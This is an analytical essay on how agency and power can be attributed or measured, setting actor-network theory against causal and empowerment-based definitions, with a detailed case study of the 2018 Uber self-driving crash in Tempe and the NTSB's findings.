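"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that a system's boundary, the source of its actions and its goals each depend on a further choice. A person's stick may count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing with it. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we credit the ball or its driver and not the wall, but which cause we identify depends on what we include in the model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

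The interlock's output depends on the signals it receives, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation. It doesn't adapt if only a change of rule counts, because its rule never changes.

Abel and colleagues make this argument philosophically and don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame. They show convincingly that choosing a frame is necessary, but they also call the choice arbitrary. Speed depends on a reference frame too, yet physicists can convert a speed measured on a train into one measured from the platform. We can do something similar at the gate, because we can read the score for every grouping from the list of combinations. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency in general.

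They also leave open how to choose a frame. One candidate comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we should treat something as an agent when that helps us to understand and predict it. On this view, we should treat the operator as an agent, since knowing that the operator wants to let lorries in helps us to predict when the gate will open. We don't need to attribute a goal to the interlock, because we can already predict everything it does from its circuit diagram.

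### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a less permissive test: agents are, roughly, systems that would change how they act if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The main example is an imaginary mouse in the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but the squares are icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. An experimenter then changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the mouse starts going left, it is choosing its direction for the sake of the effects of that choice.

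The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by making its position no longer affect whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

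If an electrician swapped the gate motor's wires so that the signal to open the gate shut it, the interlock would keep sending the same signals, so it isn't an agent. The operator would soon notice and start giving the command at different times. The vendor would adapt too, if it cared about the gate.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but designers who knew about the heater would have built a different thermostat. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Most trained programs stop adapting when training ends, so the training process counts as an agent but the finished program usually doesn't. By this reasoning, the interlock and its engineers together form an agent. This resembles Latour's account of the speed bump, in which the engineers'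 work goes on slowing cars after the engineers have left, but Kenton and colleagues have a reason for including the engineers and leaving out the cement.

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the model includes. Kenton and colleagues apply the algorithm to a program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one agent that tries to increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both ways of drawing the boundary, but they reject a model in which only the critic is an agent, because it implies that the program isn't trying to influence its reward.

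The algorithm can also go wrong when a model omits a decision but includes the things it directly affects, because the algorithm then labels those things as decisions. Suppose a modeller at the warehouse has never heard of the vendor. The vendor starts to pay for wear on the gate, and the gate opens less often. This seems to happen because opening the gate now costs more, so the algorithm would label the gate's position as a decision, although the actual decision was the vendor's.

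Kenton and colleagues found that their algorithm merges a person and a robot with a shared goal into one agent, which they count as an error. The algorithm would do the same to an operator and a vendor who both cared only about getting lorries through quickly.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The algorithm depends on distinguishing ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes on one trial, from mechanism variables, such as the rule it uses to choose. But the definition doesn't settle which variables are mechanisms. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version and none in the other.

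Kenton and colleagues partly answer this by describing repeated trials, in which a mechanism is something that stays in place long enough for the mouse to learn about it. This rule is sensible, but it makes agency depend on how long a change lasts. If the electrician swapped the wires for a single attempt, the operator could not adapt and would look just like the interlock.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts a version of Kenton's definition but treats agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat can't adapt, a language model adapts to what it reads during a session, and a person can abandon a whole strategy. The paper also draws the boundary around groups of language models, tools and human users, and argues that a group can have abilities that none of its members has. An operator and a vendor who phone each other could together handle a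 change that neither could handle alone, such as a fault that makes the gate open only when they both act within the same second. If they never talk, the pair still has 1 bit of joint empowerment, but neither is in a position to achieve the coordination needed to use it.

### Where the buck stops

In the 1991 collection that Law edited, Callon had used "intermediary" more broadly than Latour, for anything that passes between actors and defines their relationship, including texts, machines, skilled people and money. He defined an actor as an intermediary that puts other intermediaries into circulation, as scientists do when they turn articles, apparatus and grants into new articles. But many things turn inputs into outputs, so Callon added that an actor is an author, meaning that people treat it as the source of what it sends out.

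Callon's example is a nuclear power station, which takes in fuel, water, files, bills and the skills of its staff, and sends out electricity, taxes and waste. Whether the station is an actor depends on where people stop when they look for an author. Callon writes that "it is a question of where the buck stops". Often people see the station as a link in a chain from the customer to the generating company and perhaps to the officials who planned it. Attribution then passes through the station, which is an intermediary, and the people and pumps inside disappear from view. At other times people doubt whether the station is safe or its staff competent, and attribution stops there. People spoke of the Chernobyl plant as an actor after its fallout reached reindeer in Lapland and sheep in Wales.

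When the warehouse gate won't open, a waiting driver may first blame the gate itself, treating it as a black box. The driver then blames the operator and, after a conversation through the window, the vendor. The actor has changed twice in Callon's sense, but nobody has touched the wiring and every empowerment score is the same as before.

Callon lists conventions that constrain how people attribute things, from laws that credit a product to a company to the unwritten rule that research funders don't sign the resulting articles. These conventions limit the number of possible actors, so a good deal of the boundary is set before any particular angry driver decides what to blame.

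Callon agrees with Abel and colleagues that the same thing can be an actor in one description and not in another, and with Kenton and colleagues that evidence should settle each case. He writes that the answer has nothing to do with metaphysics. For evidence, Callon would read the contracts and complaints to see whom people treat as the author, while Kenton and colleagues would change the effects of opening the gate and see who responds.

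These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the vendor has disabled the gate and the drivers all blame the operator, who is pressing the button. In Callon's terms the operator is the actor, but the operator has 0 bits of empowerment and the vendor has 1. The drivers are therefore blaming someone who couldn't have let them in. Callon has good reason to record their belief, because it has effects of its own. For example, an operator who is tired of complaints may prop the gate open with a brick. But Callon tells the observer to collect every such definition and reject none in advance, so the description includes the belief alongside the vendor's setting.

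Latour gives a partial reply in the same collection. He says an analyst can judge a statement without leaving the network, by comparing what one actor says about another with what the other says about itself. The vendor's own records would show that it had disabled the gate. But if the vendor doesn't keep honest records, somebody has to enable the gate and see whether the operator's button works, which is the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues recommend.

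Callon also suggests that something lies outside a network if bringing it in would weaken the agreement and shared rules among those already inside. This test may suit a group of firms developing a product together, but it is a poor guide to power. A vendor in a bitter dispute with the warehouse would count as outside the network but could still keep the gate shut.

### Which boundary to use

In Callon's account, the participants draw the boundary and the analyst follows them. Abel and colleagues have an observer draw it, and the field has yet to work out what makes one choice better than another. Kenton and colleagues also leave the choice of variables to the modeller, but they advise choosing variables the modeller can measure and change, and including whatever matters to the people or systems in the model.

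The gate example suggests a stricter requirement, that a boundary used to measure power should not leave anyone in the environment who would respond to what the agent does. Suppose the vendor's staff disable the gate half the time, apparently at random, and an analyst measures the operator's power as 0.32 bits. The operator then begins to open the gate at night, which raises the vendor's repair costs, and the staff begin to disable it every night. The score is now wrong, though it would still be right if a coin had been making the decisions. The analyst could have discovered that the vendor needed its own boundary by testing beforehand whether the supposed noise responds to costs.

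Nobody can follow this rule to the end, because the vendor's bank, its insurers and its other customers would all respond to something. How far the analyst should go depends on the measure's time horizon. Only the operator's command and the vendor's setting can move the gate in the next minute, but over a year the warehouse can buy a different gate.

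## Can an actor-network itself be measured?

Latour and Callon both tried to measure actor-networks in the early 1990s. Their measures apply to a network, whereas empowerment and POWER apply to a single agent. Latour and two colleagues counted the people and things that hold an innovation together. Callon asked how far the members of a network agree, and how hard it would be to undo what they have set up.

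### Turning a story into a graph

*A Note on Socio-Technical Graphs* (Latour, Mauguin and Teil, 1992) describes a way to map how an innovation gains, loses and replaces people and things. It uses two axes, association (AND) for what joins the plan and substitution (OR) for what changes in it. Latour had already plotted the hotel key on these axes (in Law, ed., 1991).

Each row of the graph shows one version of the story, with later versions below earlier ones. A dividing line separates everything that goes along with the innovator's plan, on the left, from everything that resists it, on the right. For example, the line moves to the right as the hotel manager wins over more guests.

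Latour coded the history of the Kodak camera in 36 such rows. Version 3, in the 1860s, consists of serious amateur photographers, paper manufacturing, and dry collodion plates prepared in advance. Version 4 keeps the photographers and the paper, drops the collodion plates, and adds gelatin plates and the companies that make them. Version 5 keeps all four elements and adds a plate-coating machine and Eastman. So half of the elements in version 4 are new, but only a third of those in version 5. The rows cover unequal stretches of time, with thirty years between versions 1 and 15 and a few months between versions 25 and 30.

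Latour and colleagues calculated indicators from graphs like this and showed how a data bank could store them. *Reading:: Social Studies of Science v22 (1993)*, a blog post by the writing researcher Clay Spinuzzi (2003) on the journal issue that carried the article, says they built the graphs in HyperCard, an early Apple program. Spinuzzi liked how the graphs made black boxes visible. An analyst can merge actants that stay together through many versions and give them one name.

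Latour also holds that the more elements a chain holds together, the more real the innovation is from its promoter's point of view. Chain length describes the Kodak project well at each stage, but it would have made a poor forecast. In version 26 Eastman gave up on the serious amateurs, who had been in the chain since version 1. Version 27 has only two entries, the ordinary amateur and the mass market, and Eastman had no camera to sell them. At that point, in the summer of 1887, the project was little more than an idea, but Eastman's greatest success came shortly afterward.

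### What the name "Kodak" added

Critics had complained that network analysts treated scientists like washing-machine salesmen, who care about packaging rather than content. Latour answered that an analyst can calculate how much packaging matters in each case. The name "Kodak" first appears in version 30, where he counts it as one actor alongside 23 others. Version 31 adds only one new actor. He concludes that we can measure the name's exact weight, and that it was small in this case.

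The calculation doesn't support that. Version 30 has seven elements that version 29 lacks, including a new camera, the price of 25 dollars and an advertising campaign. The graph doesn't separate the effect of the name from those of the other six. The only new actor in version 31 is the camera's "triumphant reception", which counts a whole crowd of enthusiastic buyers as one. If Latour had counted each buyer, the same name would have looked enormously important.

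The figure of 23 is just as unstable, because it depends on how entries are counted. The abridged table in Latour's chapter lists nine entries for version 30, not 24. One of them, flexible film, stands for a long series of earlier experiments with paper, collodion and gelatin. Counting those experiments separately raises the total and reduces the name's share.

Latour's other example is more convincing because only one thing changes. In *The Little Prince*, a Turkish astronomer wearing his national costume announces his discovery of an asteroid, and his colleagues laugh at him. He later gives the same demonstration in a European suit, and they accept it. The clothes made the difference, though Latour adds that this doesn't make ties essential to mathematics. To judge the effect of the name "Kodak" in the same way, we would need to know how the same camera sold under a duller name.

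### American Bell and the courts

The historian W. Bernard Carlson and the psychologist Michael Gorman criticized the graphs in the same issue. Carlson objected that one can't explain success by counting actants and assuming that the longer network wins. American Bell, a fairly small telephone company, had beaten the much larger Western Union with the help of a few patents that nobody could overturn. He thought the quality of those patents mattered more than the number of American Bell's allies.

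Latour and colleagues replied that the longer network had won after all, because the patents had connected American Bell to the legal system, which was far larger than Western Union.

Spinuzzi calls this a neat trick but also an escape hatch. Carlson could have looked behind Western Union in the same way and found other networks. If both sides keep looking, the two networks eventually overlap and may include the same banks or judges.

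The reply explains well that a patent is powerful because courts will enforce it, which a historian who mentioned only the piece of paper would miss. But this explanation doesn't require counting actants. Latour and colleagues found the extra actants after they knew who had won, so their rule could have fit either result. To test it, somebody would have to write down coding rules, apply them to many business disputes using only documents from before the outcome, and see whether the longer network usually won. According to Spinuzzi, Latour and colleagues gave no guidelines for coding. James K. Scott, who had used the graphs in his own research and recommended them, still complained that the method gives no way to choose which texts to code.

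Carlson and Gorman also pointed out that many of the texts are reconstructions written after the event. They preferred to map the inventors' mental processes. Latour ridiculed this, asking whether they had documents unknown in France that let them observe minds directly. He said his graphs compare people's accounts. That defence is sound, but it means the indicators measure accounts, so a writer who goes into more detail will seem to describe a longer network.

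Actants can't be counted until someone decides how finely to divide things and where to stop. Once both are decided, counts from the same coder are comparable, and a sudden drop between two versions may be informative. Empowerment also requires such decisions, but it is less sensitive to how finely things are divided. Whether an analyst treats the interlock at the warehouse gate as one component or forty, an operator with the vendor's permission still has 1 bit of empowerment, because the gate has two positions.

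Latour seems to have lost interest in counting. When he described the broken overhead projector in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he asked how many actants were really there, and answered that the philosophy of technology we need has little use for arithmetic. In the same book he still used the axes of association and substitution to describe change, but he no longer hoped to get totals from them.

### Callon on when to count

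In his chapter for Law's collection, Callon proposes two properties that a network can have to varying degrees, convergence and irreversibility, instead of counting the network's members.

Convergence, as Callon defines it, combines alignment and coordination. Alignment is agreement, and it is perfect when two parties describe themselves, each other and whatever passes between them in the same way. It breaks down when workers refuse the role a machine gives them, or when borrowers reject the conditions of a loan. Coordination refers to shared rules, and it is strong when a network has its own rules on top of the general ones, as French winemakers do with their controlled names of origin. In a convergent network, a salesperson with an angry customer knows which engineer to call and how to describe the fault, and the engineer's advice comes back in a form the salesperson can use.

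An arrangement is more irreversible the harder it is to return to a time when it was only one option among several, and the more it shapes later arrangements. A skilled machinist depends on a particular machine, the machine's maker depends on machinists with that skill, and each new purchase or apprenticeship makes a different system harder to introduce. Callon thinks that irreversibility increases as an arrangement gains more, and more varied, connections, because anyone who wants to change one part has to renegotiate the rest. He adds that nobody can measure irreversibility until somebody challenges the arrangement, and that every arrangement remains reversible in principle.

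To measure convergence, he suggests collecting the relevant texts and counting how often they define the actors and their relationships in the same way. This method would have been badly misleading at St Brieuc, where the researchers, their colleagues and the delegates largely agreed, while the fishermen who later raided the reserve had written nothing. Counting texts favours people who write them, so it can make an alliance look firm when its spokesmen agree only with each other.

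More importantly, Callon claims that numbers become appropriate as a network becomes harder to reverse, because its members standardize the points where they meet and these standards introduce quantities. The simplest standards have two values, since a plug either fits a socket or doesn't. Others set thresholds, such as the current at which a fuse blows or the 20 potential clients that a salesman must contact each month. Eventually an analyst can relate such quantities to one another. In Callon's example, a computer that reaches 10 megahertz opens up the market for desktop publishing and can be priced above 10,000 dollars.

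In a network like this, he says, "one is bound to count and calculate". When the members are still arguing about who does what, calculation would misrepresent them, and it is "better just to tell a story". On this view, whether to use numbers or narrative depends on the state of the network, not on the analyst's theory of knowledge.

### Which systems suit a measure of power

Callon wasn't writing about AI, but his claim is relevant to empowerment and POWER because both need lists of possible actions and results, which people produce when they standardize something. The warehouse gate was easy to analyse because an engineer had already reduced the vendor's wishes to one signal, the operator's to another, and the result to open or shut. Latour similarly writes in his chapter that we can predict how actors will respond to an innovation only when it is already a black box and the actors have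 a stable history, and that these cases interest him least.

Callon's distinction needs correcting, because a system can be unpredictable from moment to moment and still be easy to measure if its frequencies are steady, as with the vendor's coin. The calculation fails when the options themselves change, or when the other parties change what they are trying to do, as when the fishermen of St Brieuc stopped going along with their delegates.

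In such a case, an analyst can still calculate the biologists' power, once assuming that the fishermen leave the reserve alone and once assuming that they raid it. If the two scores differed widely, the fishermen's cooperation would be the thing to investigate. Callon's method of telling the story from several points of view is a good way to find which assumptions to vary.

The hotel manager's language-model agent is partly standardized. Its connection to the billing system accepts a known set of charges, so an analyst can list what the agent could do to a guest's bill, but no one can list all the messages it might write or how guests would respond to them. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating an agent's influence from logs, but the estimate depends on the conditions in which the agent produced those logs. If guests began sharing ways to avoid the charges, an estimate of the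 agent's influence over them from last month's logs would no longer be accurate.

Callon thought that the members of a completely convergent network have no real choice. If so, power would be easiest to calculate where nobody has any. Empowerment avoids this result because it counts every action an agent could take, however unlikely. For example, a clerk who has approved every payment for twenty years could still refuse the next one. That possibility matters for working out who could stop a fraudulent payment, even if it can be ignored when forecasting next month's payments.

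### Why a network graph is not an actor-network

Since the 1990s, researchers have had far more data about connections, and programs to analyse it. Social network analysis represents people or other items as points (nodes) and their relationships as lines (edges), and calculates measures such as how central each node is. Because actor-network theory also uses the word "network", this method might seem able to measure actor-networks.

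Latour rejected the idea in a dialogue between a professor and a student in *Reassembling the Social*. The student assumes that actor-network theory applies to some company executives because he has found that they form a network. The professor replies that the student is confusing the object with the method. A researcher can use the theory to describe a state of mind, which looks nothing like a network, and can describe a subway without using the theory.

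Venturini, Munk and Jacomy (2019) explain in *Actor-Network VS Network Analysis VS Digital Networks* that digital records leave out much of what matters, such as corridor conversations at conferences, and that the platform affects what it records. Someone who follows a hashtag may be learning about public opinion or only about Twitter.

The mathematics also treats all connections as the same kind of thing. When a researcher puts several kinds of relationship into one graph, someone has to decide how many Facebook "likes" equal one comment. Hostility is even harder to represent, because standard methods usually treat opponents as people who lack a connection, though actors may be defined by their enemies as much as by their friends. Researchers looking for factions among Wikipedia editors had to group people who undid the same opponents' edits.

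Time causes the most serious problem. Graphs are good at showing movement through a fixed structure, such as trains on a railway, but in actor-network theory the movement creates the structure. Venturini and colleagues compare this to children leaving trails as they run through uncut grass. They note that none of the diagrams in the theory's founding texts is a network graph, and that most include time. One advantage of the 1992 graphs is that they include time, since every row is a new state of the alliance.

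Venturini and colleagues still think that network graphs are useful, just as a map is useful without looking like the land. They favour a layout in which all nodes repel one another and each edge pulls its two ends together like a spring. When the forces balance, closely connected nodes sit in clusters with emptier space between them. The reader can see where associations are dense or sparse without having to draw a sharp boundary around any group.

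Density is a poor guide to control, however. In a graph of everyone who deals with the warehouse, the drivers, guards and office staff would form a dense cluster, and the gate's vendor would sit at the edge, connected only to the interlock. The vendor could still keep the gate shut. To see this, a researcher would have to know what passes along that connection, which looks the same in the graph as one between two drivers who greet each other.

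### Is agency a quantity?

Some anthropologists would object to any such measurement. Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist, defines agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act", meaning that people's language and culture affect how they can act and what counts as acting. She argues that researchers should describe the different kinds of agency because it is not a quantity they can measure.

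Fieldwork cases that Vorhölter (2024) collects in *Agency* support her view. In Samoan political assemblies, people judge a speaker by whether he does what someone in his position ought to do, and rarely speculate about his intentions. Scoring him on how well he carries out his personal plans would apply a standard the assembly doesn't use. The anthropologist Sherry Ortner studied Sherpas in Nepal who work for foreign climbers, who had the money and set the terms. The Sherpas understood deaths on the mountain through their relations with gods and demons, and over time these beliefs led to small but important changes in how expeditions worked. Ranking the climbers above the Sherpas would correctly reflect who set the wages, but it would miss the Sherpas' influence on the expeditions.

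Ortner also distinguishes agency as the pursuit of one's own projects from agency as power, which covers dominating and resisting others. Ahearn's objection is strongest for projects, because two people may not want comparable things. POWER avoids this problem by averaging over a list of goals that the analyst chooses, so a Sherpa's score would depend on whether the list included keeping the gods' favour.

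The objection is weaker for narrow questions about power. Whether a climber can dismiss a Sherpa, or a vendor can shut a gate, doesn't depend on how the people involved understand action. Empowerment can measure the vendor's influence over the gate, but Ahearn's argument gives a good reason not to treat that as a measure of how much of an agent the vendor is.

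## What do actor-network descriptions show about real automated systems?

Actor-network descriptions of automated systems include people and things that a search for one responsible agent tends to miss, but they seldom show which of them could have changed the outcome. The best-documented case for testing this claim is the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber test car struck her in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018.

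### The crash in Tempe

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

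| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | Car keeps its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Car keeps its speed |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Car keeps its speed |
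| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Car keeps its speed |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Too late to steer round her; a one-second pause in braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

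The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but each reclassification erased the record of her movement. The software also treated unknown objects as stationary, and Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

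With 1.2 seconds left before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had added a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If a crash was still unavoidable when the pause ended, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, but it would not brake hard to soften the impact.

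The Volvo's factory-fitted system, which warned drivers about pedestrians and braked automatically, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, tried the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

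Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then made logging easier with a tablet and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

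Uber banned operators from using phones and recorded them on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They usually checked only after someone reported a problem, and they sometimes found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

### What the board and the courts decided

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency, and it traced these failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The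 board doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. It gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out, so we can't tell whether it thought the evidence was too weak or the law didn't apply to a company in Uber's position.

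Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and that her lawyer said Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, which had recorded no input from her.

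Gizmodo reported that the plea ended a long debate about who was to blame, and that the human was. In Callon's terms, people had overlooked the car and the company and held Vasquez ultimately responsible.

### The crash as a network

An actor-network description puts off that last step and first collects whatever made a difference. Applied to the NTSB's findings, it includes the overlapping radar frequencies and the lack of a rule for which system controlled the brakes. These led engineers to switch off a device that brakes for pedestrians and rely on a person instead, whereas Latour's historians had replaced a bored porter with a spring. Like the porter, Vasquez faced long hours in which almost nothing went wrong. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse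 at catching a machine's failures as those failures become rarer.

The tablet is a less obvious actant. It was a mediator, though it seems to be an intermediary that passes an operator's notes to the engineers unchanged, because it made the second operator look unnecessary when that person had done more than type. A colleague in the next seat can spot a pedestrian, and most people would find it harder to watch a television show at work with someone sitting beside them.

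The road belongs in the description too. The central strip had an X-shaped pattern of red bricks that looked like a footpath, though signs told people not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Investigators never found out how Herzberg reached the strip, so nobody knows whether the bricks encouraged her to cross there.

This description explains why so much depended on one person's attention, which "a distracted driver killed a pedestrian" leaves out. Radar interference, a logging tablet and a wish to run more cars had each led to the loss of some other protection. Actor-network theory deserves little credit for this finding, though, because the NTSB reached it through ordinary accident investigation, in which it looks for missing "layers of safety redundancy". Its investigators also relied on Uber for much of what they knew about the software.

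The description also has a drawback. It includes the bricks, the missing side reflectors on Herzberg's bicycle, the tablet and the decision to cut the crew as things that made a difference, but the method gives a reader who wants to prevent another death no reason to start with the crew.

### Who could have changed what

The actors on this list differ in whether they could have changed or stopped what happened. During the last five seconds, Vasquez was the only person in the car who could brake. The software could also brake, but its rules left it no alternative to what it did, like the interlock on the warehouse gate. Uber's managers and engineers could do nothing in that time. Calculated over those five seconds, Vasquez's empowerment over whether the car hit Herzberg would be about 1 bit, and that of everyone at Uber's offices would be 0.

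The answer is very different for the previous six months, when Uber could have kept the second operator, watched its camera recordings or tested more slowly. Vasquez could have put her phone away, complained about working alone or resigned, but she had no say over how the software braked.

The changes Uber made after the crash are the best evidence of what it could have changed before. It resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had removed the one-second pause, and the software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it. Each car carried two operators and a camera that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began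 braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided it. Some of these fixes took engineering work that might not have been ready in March 2018, but adding a second operator required none, since Uber had employed one in every car a few months earlier.

The governor of Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. He could presumably have done so at any time, since companies that kept an operator in the car didn't have to apply for permission to test. Like the organizations that paid for the scallop experiment, the state hardly appears in the story until it uses its power.

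The choice of time horizon therefore largely determines who gets blamed. The NTSB's probable cause names Vasquez and covers a single trip, throughout which her phone distracted her. Most of its contributing factors name Uber and Arizona and cover the preceding months. Both findings are correct. But the five-second score also overstates Vasquez's control, because it counts looking up as an option and leaves out how hard it is to keep looking up for hours when nothing happens. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor at this task".

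### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the way blame falls on people in Vasquez's position. Engineers design a car's crumple zone to collapse in a crash and absorb the force, which protects the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the organization behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

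Elish developed the idea from two older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control room light indicated that it had shut, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Early explanations stressed the operators' mistakes. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases a machine left people to handle a confusing situation at a critical moment, and much of the public discussion then focused on their mistakes.

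Unlike a list of actants, the idea predicts where the attribution of blame will stop, and it compares the blame a person receives with the control that person had. That comparison requires judging what the person could have done, which is the kind of counterfactual question that actor-network theorists usually leave aside.

Tempe fits the pattern in its legal outcome, since the operator was convicted and the company was never charged. It fits less well on control, because the Air France pilots were trying to save their plane, while Vasquez, on the NTSB's evidence, was watching a show against her employer's rules and would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. It seems fairer to say that the criminal process concentrated the blame on her than that it blamed someone helpless. Uber could have been partly responsible without her being innocent, and her own lawyer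 asked only that the company share the blame.

### Who decides when a weapon is autonomous?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Jutta Weber, a philosopher, applied a related approach to weapons in *Human–Machine Autonomies* (2016), using written sources. They traced the word "autonomy" from Enlightenment philosophy, where it meant governing oneself by reason, through cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control, to robotics research and American military planning documents. In the later texts, the word came to mean little more than a machine's ability to pursue a task without someone steering it.

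Suchman and Weber concluded that autonomy is an effect of how people and machines are arranged, and that neither a person nor a weapon has it alone. An official who asks only whether a drone is autonomous overlooks the people who chose its sensors, wrote its target list and set how long an operator has to object. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians. This depends on understanding a situation as it unfolds, and Suchman and Weber doubted that programmers could specify it in advance. They thought shared agency excused no one and made it more important to keep people in a position to judge and to answer for the result.

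If critics ask only the single-agent question, whether the weapon decides for itself, a government can satisfy them by keeping a person at a console. Suchman and Weber argue that this isn't enough, because a person who has four seconds to respond to a red box on a screen may have little to decide. Vasquez's situation in the Volvo shows that this worry is realistic. But from documents we can learn only how planners describe human control. To find out whether an operator can refuse a strike in practice, researchers would have to observe operators at work or test them, using a machine that is sometimes wrong.

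### How scientists share judgement with AI

*Reassembling Agency* (2025), by the sociologist Francis Lee, examines what happens to human judgement when biologists start to use AI. Lee drew on interviews, documents and laboratory visits going back to 2011. He follows actor-network theory's rule that a researcher shouldn't decide beforehand which participants shape the work, and adds that scientists themselves argue about which ones do. He calls their effort to arrange who or what makes the judgements "agencing".

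Lee describes three styles of scientific work. Some scientists study a few specimens in great detail and trust their own observations, like a group that photographs animals every day as their amputated limbs grow back. Scientists who handle huge numbers of samples can't know each one, so they rely on algorithms to remove noise and make the samples comparable, and they worry more about bias in the data than about losing touch with it. In the machine-learning style, people prepare data for a model and then check its predictions. A computer scientist with 30 years' experience told Lee that about 85 per cent of machine learning is work on data, though he admitted he was exaggerating a little. The styles overlap, and a single laboratory may use all of them.

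Lee's main finding is that a laboratory that borrows a trained model also imports judgements that other people made elsewhere, about which data to include and what counts as a correct answer. Crediting a discovery to "the AI", or to the biologist who ran the model, leaves those people out. Lee thinks this pattern is old, because statisticians in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries already relied on data that others had collected. He concludes that talk of AI replacing the scientific method is greatly exaggerated.

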